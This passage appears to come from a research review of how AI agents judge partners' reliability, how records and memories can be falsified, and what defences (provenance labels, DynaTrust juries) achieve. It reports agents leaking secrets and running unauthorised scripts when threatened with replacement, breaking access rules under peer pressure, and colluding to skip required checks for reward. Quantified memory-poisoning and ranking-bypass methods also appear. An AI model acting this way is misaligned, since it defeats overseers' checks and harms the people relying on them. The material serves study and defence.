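| Qwen, coding | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama, coding | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |

Accuracy changed only modestly in the Flip test, and Llama's accuracy in mathematics rose. The published percentages imply about 37 mathematics problems and 74 coding problems, so a drop of 10.8 points in mathematics is four problems. The models evidently made little use of the record. When the peers also showed their reasoning, accuracy in the Flip test stayed between 81% and 89%.

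If a model can see from the reasoning that one peer is right, it should ignore the record and accept that peer's answer. The low scores in the All-Wrong test are harder to justify, because Qwen could solve about 65% of the mathematics problems when trained to work alone, but only 5% when two peers gave wrong answers.

The training probably encouraged models to follow their peers. One of the two peers was right on every training problem, so a model could earn its reward by choosing between their answers without solving the problem itself. The All-Wrong test shows how badly that habit can fail, but it doesn't show that models without such training would follow their peers as closely.

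Other work finds conformity in a wider range of models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports how often 12 models adopted a wrong answer from a group of seven peers, and how this changed as some of the peers contradicted it. When no peer contradicted the answer, models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time, and models with at least 27 billion conformed 7.1% of the time. One dissenting peer slightly reduced conformity in the large models but not in the smaller ones, which gave up the wrong answer only as the dissenters approached a majority. Relying on the number of peers who give each answer is reasonable when they judge independently, but it ignores which peers have been right before.

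In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), instructions that made models keep their correct answers under peer pressure also made them reject correct answers from their peers. When the peers all agree, the model has only its own answer and theirs to go on, and an instruction can only make it favour one or the other. A track record could make the model more selective by giving it a reason to defer to some peers and not others.

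### Reading the record first

Zhou and colleagues try to make models use the record by splitting the task into two steps. In the first step, the model sees only the record and summarises how reliable each peer has been. In the second, it sees that summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the record. Because the model writes the summary before it sees the new answers, it can't base its view of the peers' reliability on how convincing those answers sound.

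Splitting the task helped even without training. On coding problems where the peers gave only answers, Qwen's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%. Qwen reached 89.2% when training also rewarded it for naming the reliable peer in the first step, compared with 75.7% when it was trained on the whole task at once. Adding the same reward without splitting the task lowered accuracy to 55.4%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers, a shortcut that the split prevents.

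They also tested newer models without training them, using four peers and harder questions. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right and three gave wrong answers with plausible errors. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when the model saw only the peers' answers and wrote its summary freely:

| Model | Alone | Peers, no record | Two steps with record | Two steps, Flip test |
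|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

The model has no record in the second column, so the gain from the second column to the third combines the benefit of having a record with the benefit of reading it first. Only the tests on the 3-billion-parameter models separate the two benefits. The gains were smaller, and sometimes negative, when the four peers were ordinary models of varying quality instead of adversaries.

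The Flip results show that Gemini and DeepSeek had come to rely too much on the record. By the beta rule, a peer with five right answers out of five has an estimated 86% chance of being right again. Gemini also gets about 86% of these questions right alone, so the record gives it no good reason to prefer the peer's answer to its own. Yet when the trusted peer was wrong, Gemini's accuracy fell to 47%. A dishonest partner could exploit this by behaving well until the stakes rose, as some of the Avalon players did. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the risk. GPT-5-mini gained the least from the record and lost the least when the trusted peer was wrong.

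A model also needs some knowledge of the subject to learn much from a partner's record, because it has to tell which past answers were correct. When asked to name the reliable peer on 40 graduate-level science questions, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were right at least 85% of the time. Qwen3 4B and 8B were right between 40% and 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Negotiators that knew whom to distrust

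A model can identify an unreliable partner and still fail to act on that information. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, each with five issues and four options per issue. A proposal needed the support of four of the five parties, including its proposer. One party's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. Each game had seven to ten deals that would satisfy all four honest parties, who could pass any of them without the saboteur.

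The agents carried nothing from one game to the next except a private trust score, from 0 to 1, for each of the others. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of forming it:

- Under the beta rule, the model counts good and bad conduct in the transcript and a program calculates the score.
- With a rubric, the model rates each party on five measures, such as how often its rejection decided a failed vote.
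- In the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria.

This version of the beta rule counts each game as one unit of evidence, however many events the model reports, and cuts the weight of older evidence by a tenth after every game. A recent failure therefore counts more than an old one, whereas the Claude models did the opposite with some failures in Chen's game.

The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning, in groups with one or two hard bargainers. In the groups with two, the honest agents ranked the saboteur last in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth game. Over all 20 games, the free-form method worked best for Gemini and the rubric worked best for Grok. The beta rule came second for both models but was the most consistent, ranking the saboteur last in about 90% to 95% of assessments.

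These scores did little for the negotiations until the agents also received guidance on how to use them. The table shows how often the parties reached a deal, with the range across the three methods:

| Model and group | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |
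| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |

None of the increases from scores alone was statistically significant. For Gemini with one hard bargainer, all three methods raised agreement by 6.5 to 12 points, so a modest benefit is possible, but ten runs per condition are too few to confirm it. Guidance made a clear difference to Grok, mainly when the scores were informative. With every score fixed at 0.5, the same guidance led to agreement in only 36.5% of games with two hard bargainers and 49.0% with one.

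Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the difference between how often a model reaches agreement and how often it could with the same scores under the best possible instructions. Nobody can test every instruction, but if one raises the agreement rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase. They therefore gave the scores that Grok had formed without guidance to Grok agents with guidance. In groups with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, although the scores were no more accurate.

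Part of the largest increase, Grok's rise from 35.5% to 66.0%, made up for a drop that the trust scores had caused. Grok reached agreement in 45.5% of games without scores, so the guided agents did about 20 points better than that baseline.

Many negotiations failed by a single vote. An honest party proposed a deal that was good enough for every honest party, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. This happened in about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely recognised in its private reasoning (0.8% of cases) that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

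The agents made some use of the scores. They accepted proposals from trusted parties more often than equally acceptable ones from distrusted parties. They also used trust to predict the saboteur's vote. Without scores, at most 13% of the proposals analysed were built to pass without that vote, compared with 19 to 37% with scores alone and 41 to 52% when guidance was added. But some voters who expected the saboteur to reject a deal concluded that it would fail however they voted, even though their own support could have passed it.

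The hard bargainers' instructions may explain part of this. They were to reject, by default, any deal that barely exceeded their minimum, and to settle only on strong evidence that the others would offer nothing better. When a Gemini agent wrote that it had to reject a deal "as a hard bargainer", it was following its role. Guidance on using trust may have helped Grok partly by giving it permission to settle.

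The role also affected how some agents judged the same conduct. With the guided free-form method, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while its more flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took constant rejection as a sign that the partner was predictable and reliable. The beta rule and the rubric mostly removed this difference because they gave every agent the same definition of good conduct.

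Both models date from 2025, and Sarker and colleagues chose them partly because they had room to improve. Two other models, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning, reached agreement about 95% of the time without trust scores, so the experiment can't show whether they would have missed much of the scores' benefit.

### Where the chain breaks

To use a record well, a model has to form the right belief about its partner and then act accordingly. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks a model's beliefs about its opponent through its written reasoning. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the model ended with the wrong belief. When it identified the strategy correctly, it learned to cooperate. But tit-for-tat behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator until the other player defects,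 so a model that has only cooperated can't tell from the record which of the two it is playing.

Models can weigh evidence badly even when they have it in view. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models gave too much weight to the first and latest events in a history. It also reports that they often held accurate beliefs, which researchers could detect in their internal activity, but didn't choose the action those beliefs implied. Writing the beliefs into the prompt didn't reliably improve the models' payoffs, much like the exact probabilities in the benchmark. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed with two available actions but reopened with three.

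In the poker experiments in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents generally made the move they announced, but the announced decision often didn't follow from their own reasoning. An operator who reads only the last line of that reasoning can therefore usually tell what the agent will do, but not whether the evidence supports it.

The smallest models tend not to form the right belief about a partner, like the two Qwen3 models that usually or often picked the wrong peer on difficult questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast mostly formed the right belief about the saboteur, but their hard bargainers often joined it in rejecting good deals. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reacted in the right direction but bought tests and protection that cost more than they were worth. GPT-5.6 Sol made hardly any of these errors, but its prompts stated every probability and cost.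 Nobody has yet given it a similar test in which it has to estimate them from a partner's record.

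## False or planted context, and protections against it

Even a model that reads a partner's record perfectly will misjudge the partner if someone has falsified the record. In several of the experiments described so far, the researchers wrote false context so that they could change one thing and keep the rest the same. Their results also suggest what an attacker with the same access could achieve, though most of these results come from games.

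### What an attacker could falsify

| What is false | Who could write it | Measured effect that suggests it would work | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relationship | Whoever writes the system prompt or assembles the earlier messages | Buyl and colleagues' scripted dialogues raised changed answers on disputed questions by 13 points | Direct, since the conversations never took place |
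| The record of past moves | Whoever can edit the log or the agent's stored notes | With 78 invented rounds in an 80-round record, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 97% of the time instead of 7% | Direct, but only in a game |
| Reports from others | Any agent that can post where the model reads | In ALIGN, Kimi-K2's cooperation fell from 73% to 22% once donors could describe their own conduct, often falsely | Direct, but only in a game, and some models resisted |
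| The partner's identity | Anyone who can post under another name, or whoever labels the messages | The words "AI-assistant user" roughly halved what the antisocial Qwen copies sent | Inferred, since no impostor took part |
| Nothing yet: the partner is honest now and plans to betray later | Nobody needs special access | Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% when the peer with the good record gave wrong answers | Partly inferred, since the researchers scripted the change |

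Only an operator, or someone who has broken into the operator's system, can put a false description of a relationship in the system prompt. A partner can claim a shared past in its own messages, but none of these experiments tested whether a model would believe that claim. A partner that plans a betrayal only has to behave well until the stakes are high enough, as some of the Avalon players did.

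Stored notes may be the easiest target, because so much of what an agent reads can end up in them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do and why, describes studies in which content from untrusted web pages, documents and code repositories entered an agent's memory, stayed there unnoticed and later influenced the agent. An attacker may therefore only need access to something the agent will read and save, not to the memory itself. This is hard to prevent through design because, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and retrieving notes freely helps agents do better on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings.

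The evidence on identity is the least direct. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues found in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) that some models accepted requests from a peer agent that they refused from a person. An attacker who could pass as a peer agent might therefore succeed where one writing as a user would be refused.

### Plain falsehoods in memory

A few false entries in an agent's memory can greatly reduce its accuracy. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi helped build, using 120 questions whose answers lie in a long chat history. For each question, the attack added three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer in ordinary language, such as the wrong number of music playlists. These exchanges made up 1.2% of the stored material, yet accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

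Aegis screens everything before storing it. In other tests, this screening caught 83% of the instructions that attackers had hidden in content, but here it refused none of the 360 false exchanges. Hidden instructions are recognisable because they tell the model to do something, whereas a false statement about a playlist looks just like a true one, so a filter would need to have the correct answer already to tell them apart.

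A partner's record is made up of the same sort of plain statements. "D got the fourth puzzle right" reads the same whether or not it is true, so content filters would probably be no better at catching planted records, although nobody seems to have tested this. It helped the attacker in this study to know in advance which questions the agent would face, but the false statements came from a single attempt. A determined attacker could try many versions.

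### When other agents put a price on help

Other agents can also lead a model away from its instructions by offering help on a condition, without falsifying anything. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports on an internal hackathon at AE Studio, in which nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping secret a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agents could use a forum with 24 other agents that contained the solution, but to get it, an agent first had to hand over the token and run a setup script.

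Agents leaked the token in 15% of 181 runs with this forum and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary forums, they leaked it in 2% of runs and never ran a script. The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those who weren't told this.

The models varied widely around this average. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every such request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. If those 50 trials are among the 181, the other models leaked the token in about 21% of their trials, so the average depends on how many trials each model ran. TechRadar concludes that cheaper models leak more. Both of the leakier models cost less than GPT-6.1-Sol, but a comparison of three models can't show whether price or some other difference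 between them explains the leaks.

These are preliminary results from a hackathon, and the two kinds of forum differed in two ways. On the swarm forum, the help came from other agents, and they demanded the agent's token in exchange for the solution. An agent on an ordinary forum had little reason to post its token. Testing a website that demanded the same token for the same solution would show whether it matters that the demand comes from other agents.

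Appealing to a past favour made an agent less likely to break a rule in a test by the security company Check Point. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by the company's research engineer Laurmaa, describes an agent on a finance team that needed a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. Ten scripted teammates posted updates on a shared board. In one condition they claimed that the restriction no longer applied, in another they argued that a brief look would do less harm than several blocked tasks, and in a third a teammate that had helped earlier asked the agent to return the favour. All three reduced rule-breaking, from 33% of runs to between 9% and 17%.

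Seeing teammates change their minds made the agent more likely to open the folder. It did so in 44% of runs with no reversals and in 98% with eight. An attacker who controlled several accounts might therefore do better by staging a change of mind than by arguing. In more than 400 violations, the agent never mentioned its teammates as a reason, so a supervisor reading its logs would have missed their influence. However, Laurmaa doesn't name the model and tuned the scenario so that the agent would be undecided.

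Timing may explain the difference between the two experiments. The finance agent had already received its favour and lost nothing by refusing to return it, whereas the coding agents had to give something before they could get help. The experiments also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

Single-turn tests are likely to miss such effects. In *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026), thousands of agents interacted in online communities over a simulated month. The agents violated privacy more in these longer social settings than in single-turn tests.

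### Proving who wrote a message

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board*, some suspected others of being impostors and proposed signing their posts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents published public keys and sent 429 signed messages that day.

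A digital signature is a code that an author computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. But an impostor can also post a public key on a board, so someone the agents already trust has to confirm which key belongs to whom.

A signature also protects only a reader who verifies it. MINT Research reports that the evaluation group METR investigated the board and found an agent acting on a signature it had never checked. It would be safer for the platform to verify every message before the model sees it and reject those that fail. The platform should also keep the private keys, since an agent that can read its own key could be persuaded to post it, much as some hackathon agents posted their token.

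Authentication stops impersonation, but a verified partner can still make a false promise, and a verified witness can still give a false report.

### Keeping track of where a record came from

The simplest way to protect a record is to keep it where the partner can't edit it. In most of the games above, the program that runs the game logs every move, so neither player can change the record. But a program can log only what it observes. It can record that a teammate submitted an answer, but unless it can check the answer, someone has to judge whether it was right.

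When a record has to include outside material, the system can label each note with its source, or provenance. Aegis treats the user's messages and the system's own settings as trusted, but not web content, tool output or messages from other agents. A writer can give its note a lower trust level than its own, but not a higher one. The label shows only how a note arrived, so it doesn't establish whether the note is true.

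Labels help only if the system uses them well. An agent can't read its whole memory every time, so Aegis ranks the notes. If *s* is how similar a note is to the question and *t* is how trusted its source is, each note scores

*w*ₛ*s* + *w*ₜ*t*,

where the two weights set how much similarity and trust matter. An untrusted note outranks a trusted one if it is more similar to the question by at least

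*w*ₜ(*t*₁ − *t*₂) / *w*ₛ,

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the trust levels of the trusted and untrusted notes. With the weights that Aegis shipped with, this margin was 0.175. The false notes, which used wording close to the questions, had an advantage of 0.32. The protection therefore made no measurable difference, and Karunanidhi reports this candidly as a mistake in the product.

Raising the weight on trust solved this problem. An untrusted note now lost 0.245 points, and similarity could add at most 0.45, so the note had to be about 0.54 more similar to outrank a trusted one. In a memory where most untrusted notes were harmless, the higher weight raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the true answers also came from untrusted sources, the ranking left them out for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

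The second situation may be the normal one for agents that work in teams, because much of what they know about their partners comes from other agents, and Aegis would label all of it untrusted. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved notes can come from each kind of source, so that untrusted notes would neither crowd out the rest nor disappear, but hasn't built this.

### When a summary hides the source

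An agent can also lose a label when it rewrites what it has read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The agent may summarise an untrusted page, so that the page's claims look like the agent's own notes. A trusted tool may repeat untrusted material. Or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that it seems independently supported.

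Chen's agents and the Avalon players had this weakness because they relied on their own summaries. A summary can drop the source of a claim, just as Kwon's memory tools dropped the doubts attached to claims.

In the system that Louck proposes, the platform records the source of each note when the agent saves it, and anything derived from an untrusted note stays untrusted, however the agent rewords it. The agent can answer questions using untrusted notes. But if such a note determines a consequential action, such as who receives a payment, the system allows the action only in one of two cases:

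- at least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail
- the user newly approves that exact action

An internal register and a confirmation from the bank would count as two sources, but two copies of the same web page would not. The user's approval covers one payee and one amount, so an attacker can't change either after the user has agreed.

Louck tested the system on eight frontier models. Attacks that hid the source of a claim succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences but never against this system, which still allowed legitimate tasks. A program also checked all 3,270 reachable states of a simplified version, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found none that broke the rule.

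The guarantee depends on the platform labeling every source correctly. It doesn't cover memory shared by several agents, which is where a team would most need it. It also covers only actions, so an untrusted claim can still affect an answer. A planted complaint might lead an agent to stop relying on an honest partner without triggering the rule, unless the platform also treats the choice of partner as a consequential action. The rule disrupts work when no second trusted source exists, because the agent then has to interrupt the user or stop.

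*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. Notes in its system contain readable hints about where a claim came from, but the system uses the platform's own records, not the wording of the note, to decide what the agent may do. An attacker therefore gains nothing by adding a label such as Kumar and colleagues' "platform-verified" to the note.

### Comparing with experience and choosing what to check

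An agent's own dealings with a partner are harder to fake than other agents' reports, provided that nobody else can edit its notes. In ALIGN, an agent could detect some of the false gossip by comparing it with its own experience. The comparison requires nothing extra once the agent has that experience, but the agent may get it by being cheated, and it has none with a new partner.

An agent can check a partner's work directly, without relying on anyone's report. Each check uses resources, so the agent has to choose when to make one. Under the beta rule, the estimated chance of failure after 20 good dealings and no bad ones is 1 in 22. If a check always prevents the loss, it is worth making when a failure would lose more than 22 times the resources the check uses. A spotless record can therefore justify skipping checks on low-stakes tasks, but not on high-stakes ones.

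This estimate depends on the next dealing resembling the earlier ones, so it doesn't hold for a partner that plans to betray the agent's trust. The agent can instead count only dealings with similar stakes. If all 20 were small, the partner has no record for large ones. The estimated chance of failure then returns to 1 in 2, and the check is worth making when a failure would cause a loss of more than 2. The agent should also vary which small tasks it checks, or a partner could learn to behave well only when it expects a check.

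### A trust score for every agent

DynaTrust automates much of this for teams of agents. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed it to catch sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular trigger appears and then turn malicious. A program represents the team as a graph, in which each agent is a point with a trust score and each line is a permitted channel between two agents. Every agent starts with a score of 1. The program then handles each instruction between agents as follows:

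1. A small language model screens the instruction and lets it through if it is clearly harmless.
2. If there is any doubt, the program forms a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states how confident it is. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
3. The program weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence, and decides whether to pass or block the instruction.
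4. It updates the sender's trust score. If the score falls below 0.3, it cuts the agent's connections and brings in a replacement that has the same role but none of its memory.

The trust score is α / (α + β), where safe instructions add to α and unsafe ones add to β. An unsafe instruction adds much more than a safe one, so trust grows slowly and should fall quickly. Both additions are larger for critical tasks.

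The score falls more slowly for an agent with a longer record of safe instructions. Suppose α starts at 1 and β at 0, and each safe instruction adds 1 to α while each unsafe one adds 10 to β. After 10 safe instructions and one unsafe one, the score is 11/21, or 0.52. After 100 safe instructions and one unsafe one, it is 101/111, or 0.91. The program would isolate the agent with 10 safe instructions after three unsafe ones, and the agent with 100 after 24.

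An agent that has behaved well for a long time can therefore misbehave more often before the program removes it, which a sleeper agent could exploit. In the researchers' own example, a run of 100 turns that included 20 attacks, the malicious agent's score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34, among others, but the program didn't isolate it until turn 69. The jury could still block individual instructions in the meantime.

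Reducing the weight of old evidence over time, as Sarker and colleagues' version of the beta rule does, would help. If DynaTrust cut the weight of earlier evidence by a tenth after every instruction, even an endless run of good behaviour would carry no more weight than 10 recent safe instructions.

### What DynaTrust catches

Li, Hu and colleagues tested the system on programming tasks, with one attack for every five harmless tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, in four common frameworks for building teams of agents. The comparison method labelled "zero trust" isolates an agent the first time it fails a check.

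| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Zero trust | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7% of attacks. DynaTrust blocked between 85.4% and 99.0% across the 20 combinations of model and framework, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 1.3% to 3.9%. These figures leave out attacks that the agents' own models refused.

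The trust scores account for only part of the success. Without them, the system still blocked 75% to 88% of attacks, though it flagged 4% to 11% of harmless tasks. The screening model alone blocked less than 10% and the jury alone less than half. It isn't obvious why the two together do so much better than the jury alone, since the screening model only reduces the number of instructions that reach the jury.

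DynaTrust's false-alarm rate of 2.2% also looks better in this test, where one instruction in six is an attack, than it would in most workplaces. If one instruction in 1,000 were an attack, DynaTrust would raise about 24 false alarms for every attack it blocked. Its weighting of unsafe instructions would then also penalize honest agents, because each false alarm would reduce trust in an agent as much as a real attack would.

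The attacks were taken from a standard collection of openly harmful requests or modelled on it. A jury would find it much harder to recognise a partner that did slightly worse work than it could or spread a false report about a colleague, and the researchers didn't test either case. They acknowledge that the jury works only if most of its members are honest and that the votes take time. If the jurors all run on the same model, they may also share blind spots. The replacement agent loses the old agent's memory but may keep its model, so it could have the same blind spots as the old agent.

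### Why distrusting everyone fails

The zero-trust rule blocked slightly more attacks than DynaTrust but completed far fewer tasks. Out of 100 attacks and 500 harmless tasks, it would block two or three more attacks and complete about 92 fewer tasks, or nearly 40 fewer for each extra attack blocked. That could be acceptable for a team that controls a power station, where one attack might do more harm than 40 failed tasks, but probably not for a team writing ordinary software.

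Zero trust removes some honest agents that have only made a mistake. Language models occasionally make errors even when no one is attacking them, so a rule that allows no errors will eventually exclude every agent, starting with the busiest.

An attacker can also exploit an agent's distrust. If an agent drops a partner after a single complaint, anyone who can post a complaint can make it lose a good partner. An agent that ignores everything from untrusted sources may lose the only accurate information it has, as Aegis did when accuracy fell to 4%. Checking everything causes delays, which can do more harm than the mistakes that checking prevents, as happened to Gemini 2.5 Flash in Chen's game.

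General suspicion does not make a model safe either. The antisocial Qwen copies suspected nearly everyone, yet they helped with malicious requests more than the other models did. Because they were suspicious of nearly everyone, their suspicion gave them no way to tell which requests to refuse.

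## When cooperation between agents goes against their instructions

Most of the protections above guard an agent against a partner that deceives it. They help much less when two agents are supposed to check each other but both benefit from skipping the check. In that case, the operator wants the agents to refuse to cooperate with each other, and more cooperation makes the result worse.

### A check that never pays

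In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang built a game in which cooperation can go against the agents' instructions. Luo, Fu and colleagues reuse the game in *PROVE* (2026) and describe it in detail. Two copies of a model work through ten episodes. In each one, an agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then judges whether its partner solved a different task correctly. The agent may accept the partner's work only if it has received the complete log of what the partner did, and must otherwise reject it.

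The logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, or 1,000 characters in total. The full log therefore never arrives, so every acceptance breaks the rule.

Each correct verdict on the partner's work adds 10 points to a shared reward. If the partner is right with probability *p*, accepting without the log earns 10*p* points on average, and rejecting, as the rule requires, earns 10(1 − *p*). Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues studied most closely, solved 87% of its tasks, so the expected reward was 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting. The agents also find out after each episode whether their verdicts were right, and an agent that follows the rule usually finds that it was wrong.

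*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that the agents are instructed to earn as much as they can while still following the rule for verdicts, so they aren't allowed to break the rule for a larger reward.

### How often the rule gave way

The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported in *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują* that pairs jointly broke the rule in 94% of sequences, the habit lasted in 79%, and both agents accepted in 66% of all episodes. Luo and colleagues give 93.6% for the first figure. They also list results by model for ten of the 50 task sequences, calculated from records that Shi, Zhang and Yang released. These results average 92%, 77% and 63% across the ten models, so the newspaper's figures look sound.

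| Model | Episodes in which both accepted | Sequences in which it lasted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 90% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 90% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 90% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 60% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 60% | 84.0% |
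| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 70% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 10% | 86.0% |

"Lasted" means that both agents accepted in one of the first six episodes and then went back to obeying at most once. Competence does not prevent rule-breaking, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and still broke the rule in 82% of episodes. A more reliable partner makes blind acceptance more rewarding, but this incentive can't fully explain the behavior, because Gemma had nearly the same one and mostly obeyed.

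The agents' acceptances were useless as checks, and the operator would have learned as much by approving everything. In Luo and colleagues' own runs of Qwen3.6-27B, 13% of all answers were wrong, as were about 14% of the answers that agents accepted. One could still sympathise with the agents, since the rule makes them reject a lot of good work.

Shi, Zhang and Yang count an episode as collusive whenever both agents accept without the log. "Collusion" is a strong word for this, because two agents can do it without coordinating. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, instead looks for a subgroup that coordinates to pursue a hidden objective, and measures the harm to the original one.

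### Three routes to the same breach

Rzeczpospolita describes three ways in which pairs came to accept against their instructions. In some pairs, the agents agreed openly, writing that the log would never fit and that both should accept and take the 20 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 90% of attempts. In others, one agent accepted alone and earned the points, and its partner then lowered its own standards. This was the typical route for GPT-5.6 Luna (62.5%). The shared reward makes this easy, because the agent still rejecting sees the points its partner's breach earned.

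Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly (68%) each decided privately to ignore the rule, without either one proposing it to the other. One Qwen3.8-27B agent explicitly noted that its instructions required a rejection, then decided they were only a guideline and accepted for the reward.

A supervisor can find collusion in agents' messages only if the agents agree to it explicitly. Cahyono ran a version of the game with three newer or smaller models and sorted 45 colluding pairs by how their collusion began. Nine pairs had made an explicit agreement, so a search of the messages for deals would have missed the other 36.

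### How one rewarded breach becomes the norm

In Luo and colleagues' runs, no agent broke the rule in the first episode. When an agent rejected, the game marked the rejection wrong 91% of the time. The agent then wrote itself a private note that stayed in its context. After 78% of these corrections, the note loosened the rule, for example by treating a matching answer as enough evidence. Agents that had written such a note accepted in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for agents that had not. Once an acceptance had earned points, the agent accepted again in 98% of cases. On average, an agent broke the rule after two corrections.

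The private notes may contribute less to the collusion than they appear to. A note that the rule can bend comes close to stating what the agent will do next, but whatever led the agent to write it could also have led it to accept. Cahyono deleted the private notes of pairs that were already colluding, and they kept accepting in 66% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Deleting the past messages instead stopped GPT-6-Luna from accepting at all, cut Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate to 45% and left DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 100%. The norm evidently survives in several parts of the record, so a developer who clears only one part may have no effect.

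In a small pilot, GPT-6-Luna kept colluding only while rewarded episodes remained in its context. Liu and colleagues similarly found that their agents kept defecting while old defections remained visible.

### What a different reward changes

According to Rzeczpospolita, Gemini 3.7 Flash's collusion fell from 72% to zero when the researchers paid agents simply for accepting. The newspaper concludes that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by the goal of judging work correctly. That is plausible, because accepting good work without the log can be justified as serving the purpose of the check, and a payment for any acceptance removes that justification. But the result covers one model, and such a payment might also look like an obvious test.

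A penalty for accepting faulty work seems a natural remedy. Luo and colleagues show why it is hard to set. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra loss of *λ* for accepting faulty work. Accepting without the log is still the better bet whenever

*λ* < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The penalty has to be larger when partners are more accurate. It must exceed about 11 when they are right 87% of the time, and 36 when they are right 95% of the time.

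Cahyono tested what happens when the reward changes after the habit has formed. For 15 pairs per model, he saved the pair's history at its second joint acceptance and resumed it several times with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
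| Agents hear that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained loss of 10 points per breach | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same loss, with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent's memory wiped, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

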